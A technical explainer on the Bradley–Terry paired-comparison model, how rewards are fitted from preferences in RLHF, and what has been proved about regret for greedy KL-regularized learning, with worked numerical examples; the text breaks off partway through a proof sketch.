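# The Bradley–Terry preference model as a simulation testbed for greedy reward learning

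## The Bradley–Terry model and how a reward is learned from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a number and uses the difference between two items' numbers to calculate the probability that one beats the other. Statisticians have used it to rate chess players, sports teams, wines, universities and academic journals. More recently, developers of large language models have used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a learner infers a reward from the comparisons, and training then shifts the language model towards answers with a high inferred reward.

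Researchers also use the model to test learning algorithms. They invent a reward, generate comparisons from it, give an algorithm only the comparisons, and then measure how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible under the invented reward. Much recent theory concerns greedy learning, in which an algorithm treats its estimate of the reward as correct, and researchers check that theory with simulations of this kind.

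### The model and its origin

The basic event is a comparison between two responses, a and b, to the same context x. In RLHF the context is a prompt and the responses are two candidate answers. Each response has a latent reward r(x, a), a hidden number that the learner never observes. The learner sees only a label from a judge, meaning whoever or whatever returns the preference: a person, another model or a simulated rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model the judge prefers a to b with probability

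P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))].

If one writes γ = exp(r) and calls γ the strength of a response, this becomes the ratio form γ(a) / [γ(a) + γ(b)], so that a response wins in proportion to its share of the combined strength. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, a)) gives the logistic form

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)].

Both forms amount to one rule: the log-odds of preferring a to b equal the difference of their rewards.

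Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with latent rewards 0, 1 and 2. B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. C beats B with the same probability, because their rewards also differ by 1. C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, so the best response still loses to the worst in about one comparison out of eight.

The idea of measuring by comparison came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone set out to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of specimens in an educational scale or opinions on disputed public issues. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the ratio formula in 1929 to rate chess players. He called its parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula independently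 in 1952, and it took their names. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), paired comparison had developed little in the quarter century between Thurstone's paper and theirs. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice in 1959, which is why some authors write Bradley–Terry–Luce.

The most useful derivation of the Bradley–Terry model starts from Thurstone's account of a comparison, in which the judge perceives each response with some error, u(a) = r(a) + ε(a), and prefers the response with the higher perceived value. Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors, which lead to what statisticians now call the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are instead independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−z)).

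To see this, fix the perceived value of a at u. Its density there is exp(r(a) − u) · exp(−exp(r(a) − u)), and the probability that the perceived value of b falls below u is exp(−exp(r(b) − u)). Multiplying the two and integrating over all u gives

P(a ≻ b) = ∫ exp(r(a) − u) · exp(−[exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] · exp(−u)) du.

Substituting s = exp(−u) gives the integral of exp(r(a)) · exp(−[exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] · s) over s from zero to infinity. This equals exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))], which is the ratio form.

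Hamilton and colleagues relate a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why a judge's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the judge registers their average, the sensation tends towards a Gaussian distribution. If the judge registers the strongest, it tends towards an extreme-value distribution, which is the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. One can use the model without accepting this psychological account, since the choice between Gumbel and Gaussian errors makes little difference at moderate gaps. In the example, Gaussian errors with the same variance would give 0.709 and 0.865 instead of 0.731 and 0.881, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models are usually very similar once fitted.

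The derivation gives two ways to simulate a comparison between *a* and *b*. The first is to add Gumbel noise to each reward and choose the option with the larger sum. The second is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose *a* if the number is below σ(r(a) − r(b)). Both methods produce labels with the same distribution.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Learning uses the model in reverse: the labels are given and the rewards are unknown. The standard method is maximum likelihood. The learner considers a class of candidate reward functions R and picks the one under which the observed labels were most probable, that is, the one that maximizes

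Σ log σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons so far. This is logistic regression on reward differences. If each item has its own free parameter, the input for a comparison is a vector with +1 in the place of the first item, −1 in the place of the second and zeros elsewhere. If the reward is linear in some features, R(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), the input is the difference φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) and the regression coefficients are θ. Reward models for language models put a neural network in the place of R and keep the same objective.

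The derivative of a single term with respect to the reward difference is 1 − σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), which is the probability that the current fit assigns to the opposite outcome. A surprising label therefore moves the estimate more than an expected one. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a win for C over A pulls their rewards apart with weight 0.119, while a win for A over C pulls them together with weight 0.881. At the maximum these pulls balance, so with one free parameter per item, each item's expected number of wins under the fit equals the number it actually won.

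Suppose judges compare each pair in the example 1,000 times and the results exactly match their expected values. C then wins 1,612 comparisons, B wins 1,000 and A wins 388, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reproduce those totals. Small samples give less precise estimates. With only ten comparisons of B and A, seven wins for B give an estimated difference of log(7/3) = 0.85 and eight give log(8/2) = 1.39, so changing one label moves the estimate by more than half a unit when the true difference is 1.

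The equations for the maximum have no closed-form solution, and Zermelo proposed solving them by iteration. Each step replaces an item's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum. The sum has one term for each comparison involving the item, equal to one divided by the combined strength of the two items compared. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) describes this iteration as certain to converge but often slow in practice, and finds that a later variant by Newman may be more efficient. Since the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, ordinary logistic regression software can also find the maximum.

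### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to each reward in the example gives 5, 6 and 7 but leaves every difference, and therefore every preference probability, unchanged. No number of labels would be enough to distinguish the two sets of rewards. Since each comparison takes place within one context, the constant can also differ between contexts, and replacing r(x, a) with r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + f(x) changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, states this as a lemma, which holds because the factor exp(f(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, either requiring the rewards to sum to zero or setting one of them to zero.

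Because of the missing constant, a fitted reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better than the second. The missing constant doesn't affect the choice among responses to the same prompt, as shown below.

The scale of the rewards, unlike their zero point, affects the comparison data. Doubling the rewards in the example would raise the probability that B beats A from 0.731 to 0.881. The noise in the judgments sets the unit in which rewards are measured. The range of rewards in a simulation therefore limits how informative each label can be. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, no response can have more than a 73.1 per cent chance of beating another, so each label is a weak signal, even between the best and worst possible responses.

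The pattern of the data causes two further problems. The first arises when some items have no link to the rest. If judges compare A with B a million times and never compare C with either, the estimated difference between A and B becomes very precise, but the reward of C could be anything. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states the general point using a graph in which an edge joins any two items that have been compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces, no amount of data can rank an item in one piece against an item in another. A reward that is linear in features can fix this, because comparisons between other responses, even in other contexts, carry information about C if the feature differences in the data cover the directions that matter for C.

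The other problem arises when one item always wins. If C wins all its comparisons, raising its estimated reward always raises the likelihood, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding this in 1957: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as a theorem that, once a convention has fixed the additive constant, Ford's condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite fit. Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when the condition fails, some fitted probabilities can equal exactly 0 or 1, and standard estimation methods run into trouble.

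This is not rare early in learning. With one comparison of each pair in the example, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.731 × 0.269, or about one time in five, and the unrestricted fit then places B infinitely far ahead of C, the better response. With five comparisons of each pair, C wins all ten of its comparisons about 11 per cent of the time. Fang and colleagues mention two remedies, a penalty on large rewards and a Bayesian prior. Wu and colleagues restrict the candidates to a bounded range. All three remedies keep the estimate finite by adding information that did not come from the labels.

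### Choices among more than two responses

The same construction covers a judge who picks the best of several responses. If independent Gumbel noise is added to every reward and the judge chooses the response with the highest total, response a wins with probability exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(b)), where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. Economists call this the multinomial logit model. With A, B and C on offer, the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the judge returns a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model applies the same rule repeatedly, with each winner removed before the next choice. The ranking C, B, A thus has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two responses, both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states its main results for multinomial feedback of this kind, with Bradley–Terry as the two-response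 case.

The extension assumes Luce's axiom, which requires the relative chance of choosing one item over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer. There are familiar counterexamples, the best known involving a red bus and a blue bus. If we add to our example a fourth response, D, which is a copy of C with one comma moved, the formula gives C and D 0.40 each and cuts B's share from 0.245 to 0.147. But a judge who regards C and D as the same answer would choose B as often as before. The formula's derivation requires independent error terms, and those of C and D are hardly independent.

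### Five assumptions in one formula

A simulation can violate any one of the model's assumptions while keeping the others, so it is worth stating them separately.

The first assumption is that a single number per response captures everything relevant to preference. This excludes cycles. If judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards reproduces their behaviour. The assumption also restricts the preference probabilities. Six responses form 15 pairs, whose preference probabilities could in principle take any values, but the Bradley–Terry model generates all 15 from five independent reward differences.

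The probability that the judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two excellent answers whose rewards differ by 1 are as hard to tell apart as two terrible answers whose rewards differ by 1. In the basic model, the order in which the judge reads the answers also has no effect. Fang and colleagues describe extensions that add a term for such influences, like home advantage in sport or an item's position in a list of search results.

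The log-odds also add up along chains of comparisons. In the example, the odds of B over A and of C over B are both e, or 2.718 to 1. The odds of C over A are their product, 7.389 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.881, as before. Good used this property to derive the model in 1955. Additivity is a stronger assumption than the previous two. Thurstone's Gaussian version also has one number per response and depends only on differences, but its log-odds are not additive. With errors of the same variance, they are 0.89 for B over A, 0.89 for C over B and 1.86 for C over A, where additivity would require 1.78. Additivity allows a learner to predict the result of a comparison that no judge has made, and those predictions are wrong when additivity fails.

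The labels must also be independent, given the contexts and the pairs. A judge who tries to stay consistent with earlier answers breaks this assumption. So does splitting rankings into pairs, because once a judge has ranked C above B above A, the label for C against A follows from the other two and adds no new noise. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis also treats the choice of pairs as independent of the rewards. A learner that gathers its own data violates this by design, because it tends to draw the responses it currently rates highly. For such a learner, it is enough that each new label, given the pair, depends only on that pair's rewards and new noise, a weaker condition that a simulated judge meets by construction.

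Finally, all labels come from one judge, or from many judges who share the same rewards. If judges agree only on the ranking, their pooled labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each judge follows it. Suppose that half of the judges have rewards 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and the other half have rewards 0, 3 and 6. In the pooled labels, B beats A and C beats B, each with probability 0.842. By additivity, C should then beat A with probability 0.966, but the pooled probability is 0.939.

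A learner is well-specified if its class of candidate models contains the process that produced the labels, and misspecified if it does not. Wu and colleagues assume that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates, a form of well-specification they call realizability. A learner can be misspecified even when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, for instance when the true reward depends on a feature the learner lacks.

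### From a reward to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, a probability distribution over responses. A language model is one. RLHF starts from a reference policy π0, a fixed distribution which is typically the language model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning, that is, after training on examples of good answers. The learner looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from π0. In symbols, it maximizes

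J(π) = E[R(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π0),

where the response a comes from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log[π(a | x) / π0(a | x)], which is zero if the policies agree and grows as they part. The regularization parameter η sets the price of departure, and a larger η means a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

This problem has an exact solution, the KL-tilted policy:

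π_R(a | x) = π0(a | x) · exp(η R(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To verify it, solve this equation for R and put the result into the objective. Within a context, J(π) becomes (1/η) · log Z(x) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_R). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only at π = π_R.

The table applies this to the example, with a reference policy that gives each response the same probability.

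| Response | Latent reward | Reference policy | KL-tilted, η = 1 | KL-tilted, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| C | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 |

The column for η = 1 matches the earlier multinomial choice probabilities because the two formulas coincide when the reference policy is uniform. The target of learning is therefore a random policy even when the reward is perfectly known. At η = 1 the KL-tilted policy achieves J = 1.309. A policy that always answers with C earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 3, which leaves 0.901, less than the reference policy's 1.000. At η = 3 the penalty is lighter, and always answering with C scores 1.634, close to the best possible 1.651. In a simulation, the learner therefore has to randomize to do well when η is small, but can come close to the optimum by always choosing the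 best answer when η is large.

The formula also shows why the undetermined constant is harmless. Adding f(x) to all rewards in a context multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. An error of scale does not cancel, so a learner whose estimates are double the true rewards will, at η = 1, adopt the policy that the true rewards give at η = 2.

### The online loop

In the online setting, the learner collects its own comparisons, one round at a time. Wu and colleagues describe the loop as follows, starting with the reference policy as the current policy.

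1. Draw a context x from a fixed distribution of contexts.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Obtain the judge's label.
4. Refit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons collected so far.
5. Take the KL-tilted policy for the new estimate as the current policy, and return to step 1.

Theorists call this problem a KL-regularized contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and finds out only about the options it tries. This one is contextual because a new context arrives in each round. The rule for step 2 varies between papers. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, both responses come from the current policy, so the data change as the policy moves away from π0. In an offline setting, steps 1 to 3 have already happened, so the learner receives a fixed dataset, fits once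 and acts.

Step 5 is greedy learning, in which the learner acts on its current estimate with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The greedy policy here still gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, whereas "greedy" in the bandit literature usually means always picking the option with the highest estimate.

The traditional alternatives adjust the estimated reward before acting on it. Optimism, the usual principle for online learning, raises a response's estimated reward according to its uncertainty, so that the learner tries responses that might turn out to be good. With linear rewards, Wu and colleagues write the optimistic estimate as R̂(x, a) plus β times an uncertainty term. This term is large when the features of a, measured from the average features under the reference policy, point in a direction that the data cover poorly. At β = 0 the learner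 is greedy. Pessimism, the usual principle for fixed datasets, lowers the estimate instead. If the collected comparisons hardly include the responses that a policy would choose, a few labels that favor a bad response by chance can make it look good, and no new data will arrive to correct the mistake.

Suppose that after some rounds the learner's estimates for A, B and C are 0, 1.4 and 1.2, which wrongly ranks B above C, the best response. C has appeared in few comparisons, so its uncertainty is 0.5, while that of A and of B is 0.1. At η = 1 the greedy policy chooses C with probability 0.396. An optimistic learner, which adds each uncertainty to its estimate, chooses C with probability 0.495, and a pessimistic learner, which subtracts it, does so with probability 0.306. Optimism happens to help here because C is the best response. If C were a bad response, optimism would waste rounds on it.

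The standard worry about greedy learning is that such a mistake might last for ever, because a learner that always picked its favourite would now show only B and learn nothing more about C. The KL-tilted learner still draws C in four rounds out of ten, and under the sampling rule of Wu and colleagues the reference policy also supplies C in a third of the rounds. The greedy learner therefore already does some of the exploration that the optimist's bonus is meant to add. The bonus also takes more computation, since confidence bounds for rewards are hard to construct outside simple cases. This difficulty is the main practical reason for wanting greedy learning to suffice.

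### Regret, and why the reward must be known

Theorists compare learners by their regret, which is how far a learner's choices fall short of the best available ones, summed over all rounds. KL-regularized regret measures the shortfall in the penalized reward J relative to the best KL-tilted policy. Temperature-zero regret counts only the reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the one with the highest true reward.

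The two regrets can differ by much in the same round. With the estimates 0, 1.4 and 1.2, the greedy policy at η = 1 has a true J of 1.150, and the best possible is 1.309, so the round adds 0.159 to the KL-regularized regret. B has the highest estimate, but its true reward is 1 and C's is 2, so the round adds 1 to the temperature-zero regret. Once further labels put C ahead of B, the temperature-zero regret stops growing, while the KL-regularized regret still grows a little each round until the estimated reward differences are exact.

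Calculating each of these figures required the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, which nobody knows when the judges are human. An experimenter can ask people to compare the answers of two trained models and report how often each wins, but a win rate shows only that one policy beats another, and both may be far from the best. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the reward before collecting any labels, and so can calculate the best policy and the shortfall from it in every round. The researcher can also repeat the run with new random numbers to separate the effect of chance from that of the method, or change the judge's rule while keeping the rewards fixed to see how much of the regret comes from the change.

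## What has been proved about greedy learning

### Greedy learning in ordinary bandits

Greedy learning, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, has a poor reputation in ordinary bandit problems, where the learner sees a numerical reward after each choice instead of a comparison. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The learner tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average reward. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better option gives 0 on its first trial and the worse option gives 1. The better option's average is then 0, and the worse option's average always stays above 0 because it includes that first success, so the learner never goes back to the better option. It loses 0.2 per round on average, or about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

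More trials at the start make such bad luck rarer, but any fixed number leaves some chance of it, so the expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An optimistic learner avoids getting stuck on the worse option because, after a single trial, the better option still has a large uncertainty and therefore a large bonus.

Greedy learning can still succeed if the contexts vary enough. Suppose a shop recommends one of two books to each reader, and a reader's taste is a number x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The books' average rewards are θ₁x and θ₂x, and the learner estimates the two slopes. Unless the estimated slopes are exactly equal, one book looks better for every reader with x above zero and the other for every reader with x below zero. Each book goes to half of the readers even when the learner has the slopes in the wrong order, so the learner can use the rewards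 to correct both estimates. This argument fails if the rewards also include an unknown constant, because one book could then look better for every reader and the learner might never recommend the other again.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) relates greedy alignment to bandit research on greedy learning with varied contexts. Bastani and colleagues (2021) rely on covariate diversity, which roughly means that the contexts vary in every direction even among the rounds in which the learner picks a given option. Kannan and colleagues (2018) rely on smoothing, in which small random perturbations make the contexts vary. Under such conditions, a greedy learner's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, and sometimes only as a power of log T.

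A KL-tilted learner also gets variation from its own random policy, so it can explore even if the context never changes. It needs this randomness because learning from comparisons can fail in a way that ordinary bandit learning does not. If a deterministic learner draws both responses from its current policy, it compares a response with itself, and the label is a fair coin flip whatever the rewards are. Such a comparison adds log σ(0) = −log 2 to the log-likelihood of every candidate reward, so it gives no evidence for one over another, and the learner never corrects its first mistake.

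Some comparisons are wasted in the same way when the policy is random but concentrated. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy is uniform. Two independent draws from the best KL-tilted policy give the same response 51 per cent of the time at η = 1 and 91 per cent of the time at η = 3. Wu and colleagues draw one of the two responses from the reference policy, so the responses match 33 per cent of the time for any η.

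### Two measures of regret

Write r for the true reward, R_t for the estimate in use in round t, π_t for the KL-tilted policy that it induces, and π* for the best KL-tilted policy. With the penalized reward J computed from the true reward, the KL-regularized regret is

Reg_KL(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)],

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. Temperature-zero regret is

Reg_0(T) = Σ E[r(x, a*(x)) − r(x, a_t(x))],

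where a*(x) is the response with the highest true reward and a_t(x) the one with the highest estimated reward.

Temperature-zero regret only partly resembles the traditional measure from the bandit literature, though Kang describes it as that measure. It scores a recommendation that the learner need not act on while collecting data, whereas the traditional measure scores the options the learner takes. Kang concedes in an appendix that temperature-zero regret is closer to what bandit theorists call simple regret, which scores a final recommendation.

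Neither measure includes the reward of the responses that users would see during learning. In the example at η = 1, the best KL-tilted policy earns an average reward of 1.575, while always answering with C would earn 2. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that knew the rewards perfectly and followed this policy would give up about 4,250 units of reward, yet both of its regrets would be zero. A learner can therefore have small regret under either definition and still permanently lose a large amount of reward to randomization, which is an intended effect of the regularizer.

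### Why a small error costs so little

The fast rates in this literature come from a short identity. By the check of the KL-tilted policy in the previous section, J(π) within a context equals (1/η) · log Z(x) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*) when the objective uses the true reward. The first term is the best achievable value, and subtracting gives

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*).

So the regret of a round is exactly the KL divergence from the best policy to the learner's, divided by η, averaged over contexts.

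Now let the learner's policy be the KL-tilted policy for an estimate R, and let δ = R − r be the error of that estimate. The ratio of the learner's policy to the best one is exp(ηδ) divided by its mean under π*. Taking logarithms and averaging under the learner's policy π_R gives the regret as

E_{π_R}[δ] − (1/η) · log E_{π*}[exp(ηδ)].

For small δ, the first term is about E*[δ] + η · Var*(δ), where the star means that a comes from π*. The second is about E*[δ] + (η/2) · Var*(δ). The means cancel, which leaves

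J(π*) − J(π_R) ≈ (η/2) · Var*(δ).

The exact regret is η times the integral, over s from 0 to 1, of s · Var_s(δ), where Var_s is the variance under the KL-tilted policy for the reward r + sδ. The table shows how accurate the approximation is in the three-response example at η = 1.

| Estimates for A, B, C | (η/2) × variance of the error | KL-regularized regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|
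| 0, 1.4, 1.2 | 0.138 | 0.159 | 1 |
| 0, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0, 1.1, 1.8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |

Each row halves the errors of the row above, and the KL-regularized regret falls to about a quarter. This happens because π* maximizes a smooth objective, so the loss from a small error grows roughly with the square of the error. Only the variance of the error across responses to the same prompt matters, so an error that is the same for all of them adds no regret. Temperature-zero regret is not smooth in this way, as the last column shows.

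### From squared errors to a logarithm

In most well-behaved estimation problems the squared error after t observations is about c/t, for some constant c that depends on the number of unknowns and the noise. If that holds for the reward differences, each round costs an amount proportional to 1/t, and the total is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T ≈ log T + 0.58.

This sum is 5.2 after 100 rounds and 9.8 after 10,000, so the last 9,900 rounds add less than the first 100. If each round instead added an amount proportional to the error itself, about 1/√t, the total would be 18.6 after 100 rounds and 198 after 10,000. This faster growth is usual without a KL penalty, and Wu and colleagues cite worst-case lower bounds of order √T for that setting.

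Early analyses of RLHF included the KL penalty in the objective but used proof techniques from ordinary bandits, so they missed this advantage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to obtain the faster rate. They show that, for small ε, a learner can bring its policy within ε of the best value of J using on the order of η/ε observations, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards needed to approximate the whole class. The earlier bound was of order 1/ε². They also prove a lower bound of the same order as their own for learners that see noisy ratings of single responses, so no algorithm can improve on the rate in general in that setting.

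Their algorithm has no optimistic bonus and collects data in two stages. The first batch provides coverage, and the second refines the estimate. The size of the first batch depends on a coverage coefficient D, which measures how well the reference policy's responses inform the learner about all the others. The total number of samples is of order max(η²D², η/ε), times the same logarithm. Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of samples at the start but doesn't change how many more are needed for further precision.

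Zhao, Ye and three co-authors followed this in 2025 with *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, which Wu and colleagues treat as the main earlier result for the online problem. It proves regret of order log T for a learner that sees rewards directly and adds an optimistic bonus, but it does not settle whether the bonus is needed.

### A logarithmic bound for greedy learning

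The 1/t argument above is incomplete because the squared error falls at that rate only if the data keep covering the responses that matter, and a greedy learner chooses its own data. The bandit that settled on the worse option had plenty of observations, but too few of the better option. Wu and colleagues show that this cannot happen to a learner that samples from a KL-tilted policy.

Their key observation takes two lines. If every candidate reward lies between 0 and 1, then exp(ηR) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does its average Z(x). The ratio of any KL-tilted policy to the reference policy is exp(ηR)/Z(x), and hence

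exp(−η) ≤ π_R(a | x) / π0(a | x) ≤ exp(η).

The learner keeps drawing every response, however wrong its estimate is. With six responses and a uniform reference policy, it draws each one at least 6.1 per cent of the time at η = 1 and at least 0.8 per cent of the time at η = 3.

The theorem concerns the online loop described in the previous section. It assumes that the true reward is one of N candidates and that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood fit in every round. The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − p,

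Reg_KL(T) = O(exp(η) · d · log(N T / p)).

The quantity d is the Eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still be wrong about a new one. Two candidate rewards' disagreement on a pair is the gap between the reward differences they predict for it. Each new pair gets a score, which is the candidates' squared disagreement on that pair divided by a positive constant λ plus the sum of their squared disagreements on all earlier pairs. The score uses the two candidates that make this ratio largest, and it is capped at 1. The Eluder dimension is the largest total score that any sequence of T pairs can produce. A pair scores highly only if two candidates that nearly agreed on the earlier pairs disagree on it. The same pair can't score highly many times, because each appearance adds to the sum of earlier disagreements.

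The proof has four steps.

1. The fit must be accurate on past comparisons. With high probability, the squared errors of the fitted reward differences, summed over all earlier pairs, stay below a constant times log(N T / p). A candidate that misjudged many of those pairs would have had a lower likelihood than the truth. This holds however the learner chose the pairs.
2. By a version of the quadratic argument above, the regret of a round is at most η times the expected squared error of a reward difference. One of the two responses comes from the reference policy, and the other from an intermediate policy, the KL-tilted policy for a reward somewhere between the estimate and the truth.
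3. The learner never samples from that intermediate policy. But both it and the learner's current policy lie within a factor exp(η) of the reference policy, so replacing one by the other multiplies the bound by at most exp(2η).
4. The bound now concerns pairs of the kind that the learner actually draws. Accuracy on past pairs limits the error on a new pair through the ratio in the definition of d, and the sum over all rounds is at most d times the logarithm from the first step.

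In step 3, the KL penalty serves the same purpose as an optimistic bonus. Without the penalty, the best policy is deterministic, so the ratio between two candidate policies can be infinite and the replacement is impossible.

Wu and colleagues prove the same orders of growth for preferences that don't follow any reward, and a matching result for fixed datasets. Later sections cover both settings.

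### The factor in front of the logarithm

The last line of the proof gives an explicit bound:

Reg_KL(T) ≤ 4η · exp(2η + 1) · d · log(N T / p).

The factor 4η · exp(2η + 1) is about 80 at η = 1, 1,190 at η = 2 and 13,200 at η = 3. It grows faster than the exp(η) in the theorem's statement, so the stated bound is stronger than the proof supports. The proof also contains a slip where it converts errors in probability to errors in reward. Because σ has a slope of at least 1/(2e) for the relevant rewards, where e = 2.718, squared errors grow by at most (2e)², but the proof multiplies by only 2e. Correcting this multiplies the factor by about 5.4, to about 440 at η = 1, and does not change the dependence on T.

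Even the smaller, printed factor gives a weak guarantee over short runs. With 100 candidate rewards, p = 0.05, η = 1 and a generously low Eluder dimension of 1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 1,170. But by the exact formula for the regret, a KL-tilted learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most η/2 per round, or 500 in total. The theorem's bound drops below this ceiling of η/2 per round only after about 2,500 rounds. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the long run but gives almost no information about its size in a run of a few hundred rounds.

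Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy bound has an exponential factor that the bound for optimism lacks, and they leave open whether it is necessary. There is some reason to doubt that it is, since the approximation (η/2) · Var*(δ) and the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues each contain only a single η. But the variance of the error depends on the data, and at large η a greedy learner may go a long time without drawing a response whose reward it has underestimated. This milder form of the bandit trap is a plausible source of the exponential factor.

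The later paper *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a general f-divergence, the average under π0 of f(π/π0) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u recovers the KL penalty, and other choices give the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. For an optimistic learner, the paper proves regret of order log T, multiplied by η and a constant that depends on f and equals 1 for the KL penalty. This bound has no exponential factor, which helps to locate the difference between the two kinds of proof. An optimistic estimate lies above the true reward, so the proof can measure the error under the learner's own policy and skip the replacement in step 3 that introduces the factor exp(2η). The paper's second algorithm uses the derivative of f to decide where to explore, and its policy comes within order 1/T of the best. Both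 algorithms explore deliberately, so neither result covers greedy learning under other penalties.

The phrase "logarithmic regret" is imprecise for the same paper's guarantee when rewards are linear. The standard bound on the Eluder dimension also grows like log T, and multiplying it by the other logarithm gives a guarantee of order (log T)², which is still far below √T.

These results don't contradict the √T lower bounds for ordinary bandits, because the KL-regularized learner has an easier target. With six responses and a uniform reference policy, the standard way to guarantee an average reward within 0.01 of the best response's is to set η = log(6)/0.01, or about 179. At that value the factor exp(2η) exceeds 10^155, which is so large that the bound's logarithmic growth in T no longer helps.

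### A total that stays bounded

Kang studies nearly the same greedy loop but measures temperature-zero regret, and proves that the total stays below a fixed bound however long the learner runs. Here the judge picks the best of K responses, all drawn from the current policy. The theorem rests on two conditions besides well-specification:

- The class of candidate rewards is compact, and each candidate is continuous in the response. Compactness means here that, for any chosen precision, a finite list of candidates approximates all the others, and that limits of candidates are themselves candidates.
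- There is a uniform reward gap. Under every candidate, in almost every context, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed Δ > 0.

If two candidates differ by less than half the gap Δ on every response, they must have the same best response, because the difference in reward between any two responses changes by less than Δ from one candidate to the other. In the example the gap is 1, so estimates that are all less than 0.5 away from the true rewards must rank C first.

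Compactness then implies that there are only finitely many rules for choosing the best response, because two candidates with different rules must lie at least Δ/2 apart somewhere, and a compact class cannot contain infinitely many candidates that far from one another. Since there are finitely many rules, any two of them disagree on a set of contexts with at least some minimum probability q > 0. A learner's temperature-zero regret is therefore zero if it uses the right rule and at least Δq per round on average if it uses a wrong one.

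The next part of the proof shows that every candidate with a wrong rule has a higher expected log-loss than the truth, by at least a fixed amount. A candidate's excess loss equals the KL divergence between the choice probabilities predicted by the truth and by the candidate. It is zero only if the candidate has all the reward differences right, and then its rule is right too. By compactness again, all candidates with a wrong rule have an excess of at least some γ₀ > 0 when the responses come from the reference policy. The learner draws responses from its own policy instead, but by the earlier bound on the ratio, the excess is still at least γ = γ₀ · exp(−2ηBK) if centred rewards lie between −B and B.

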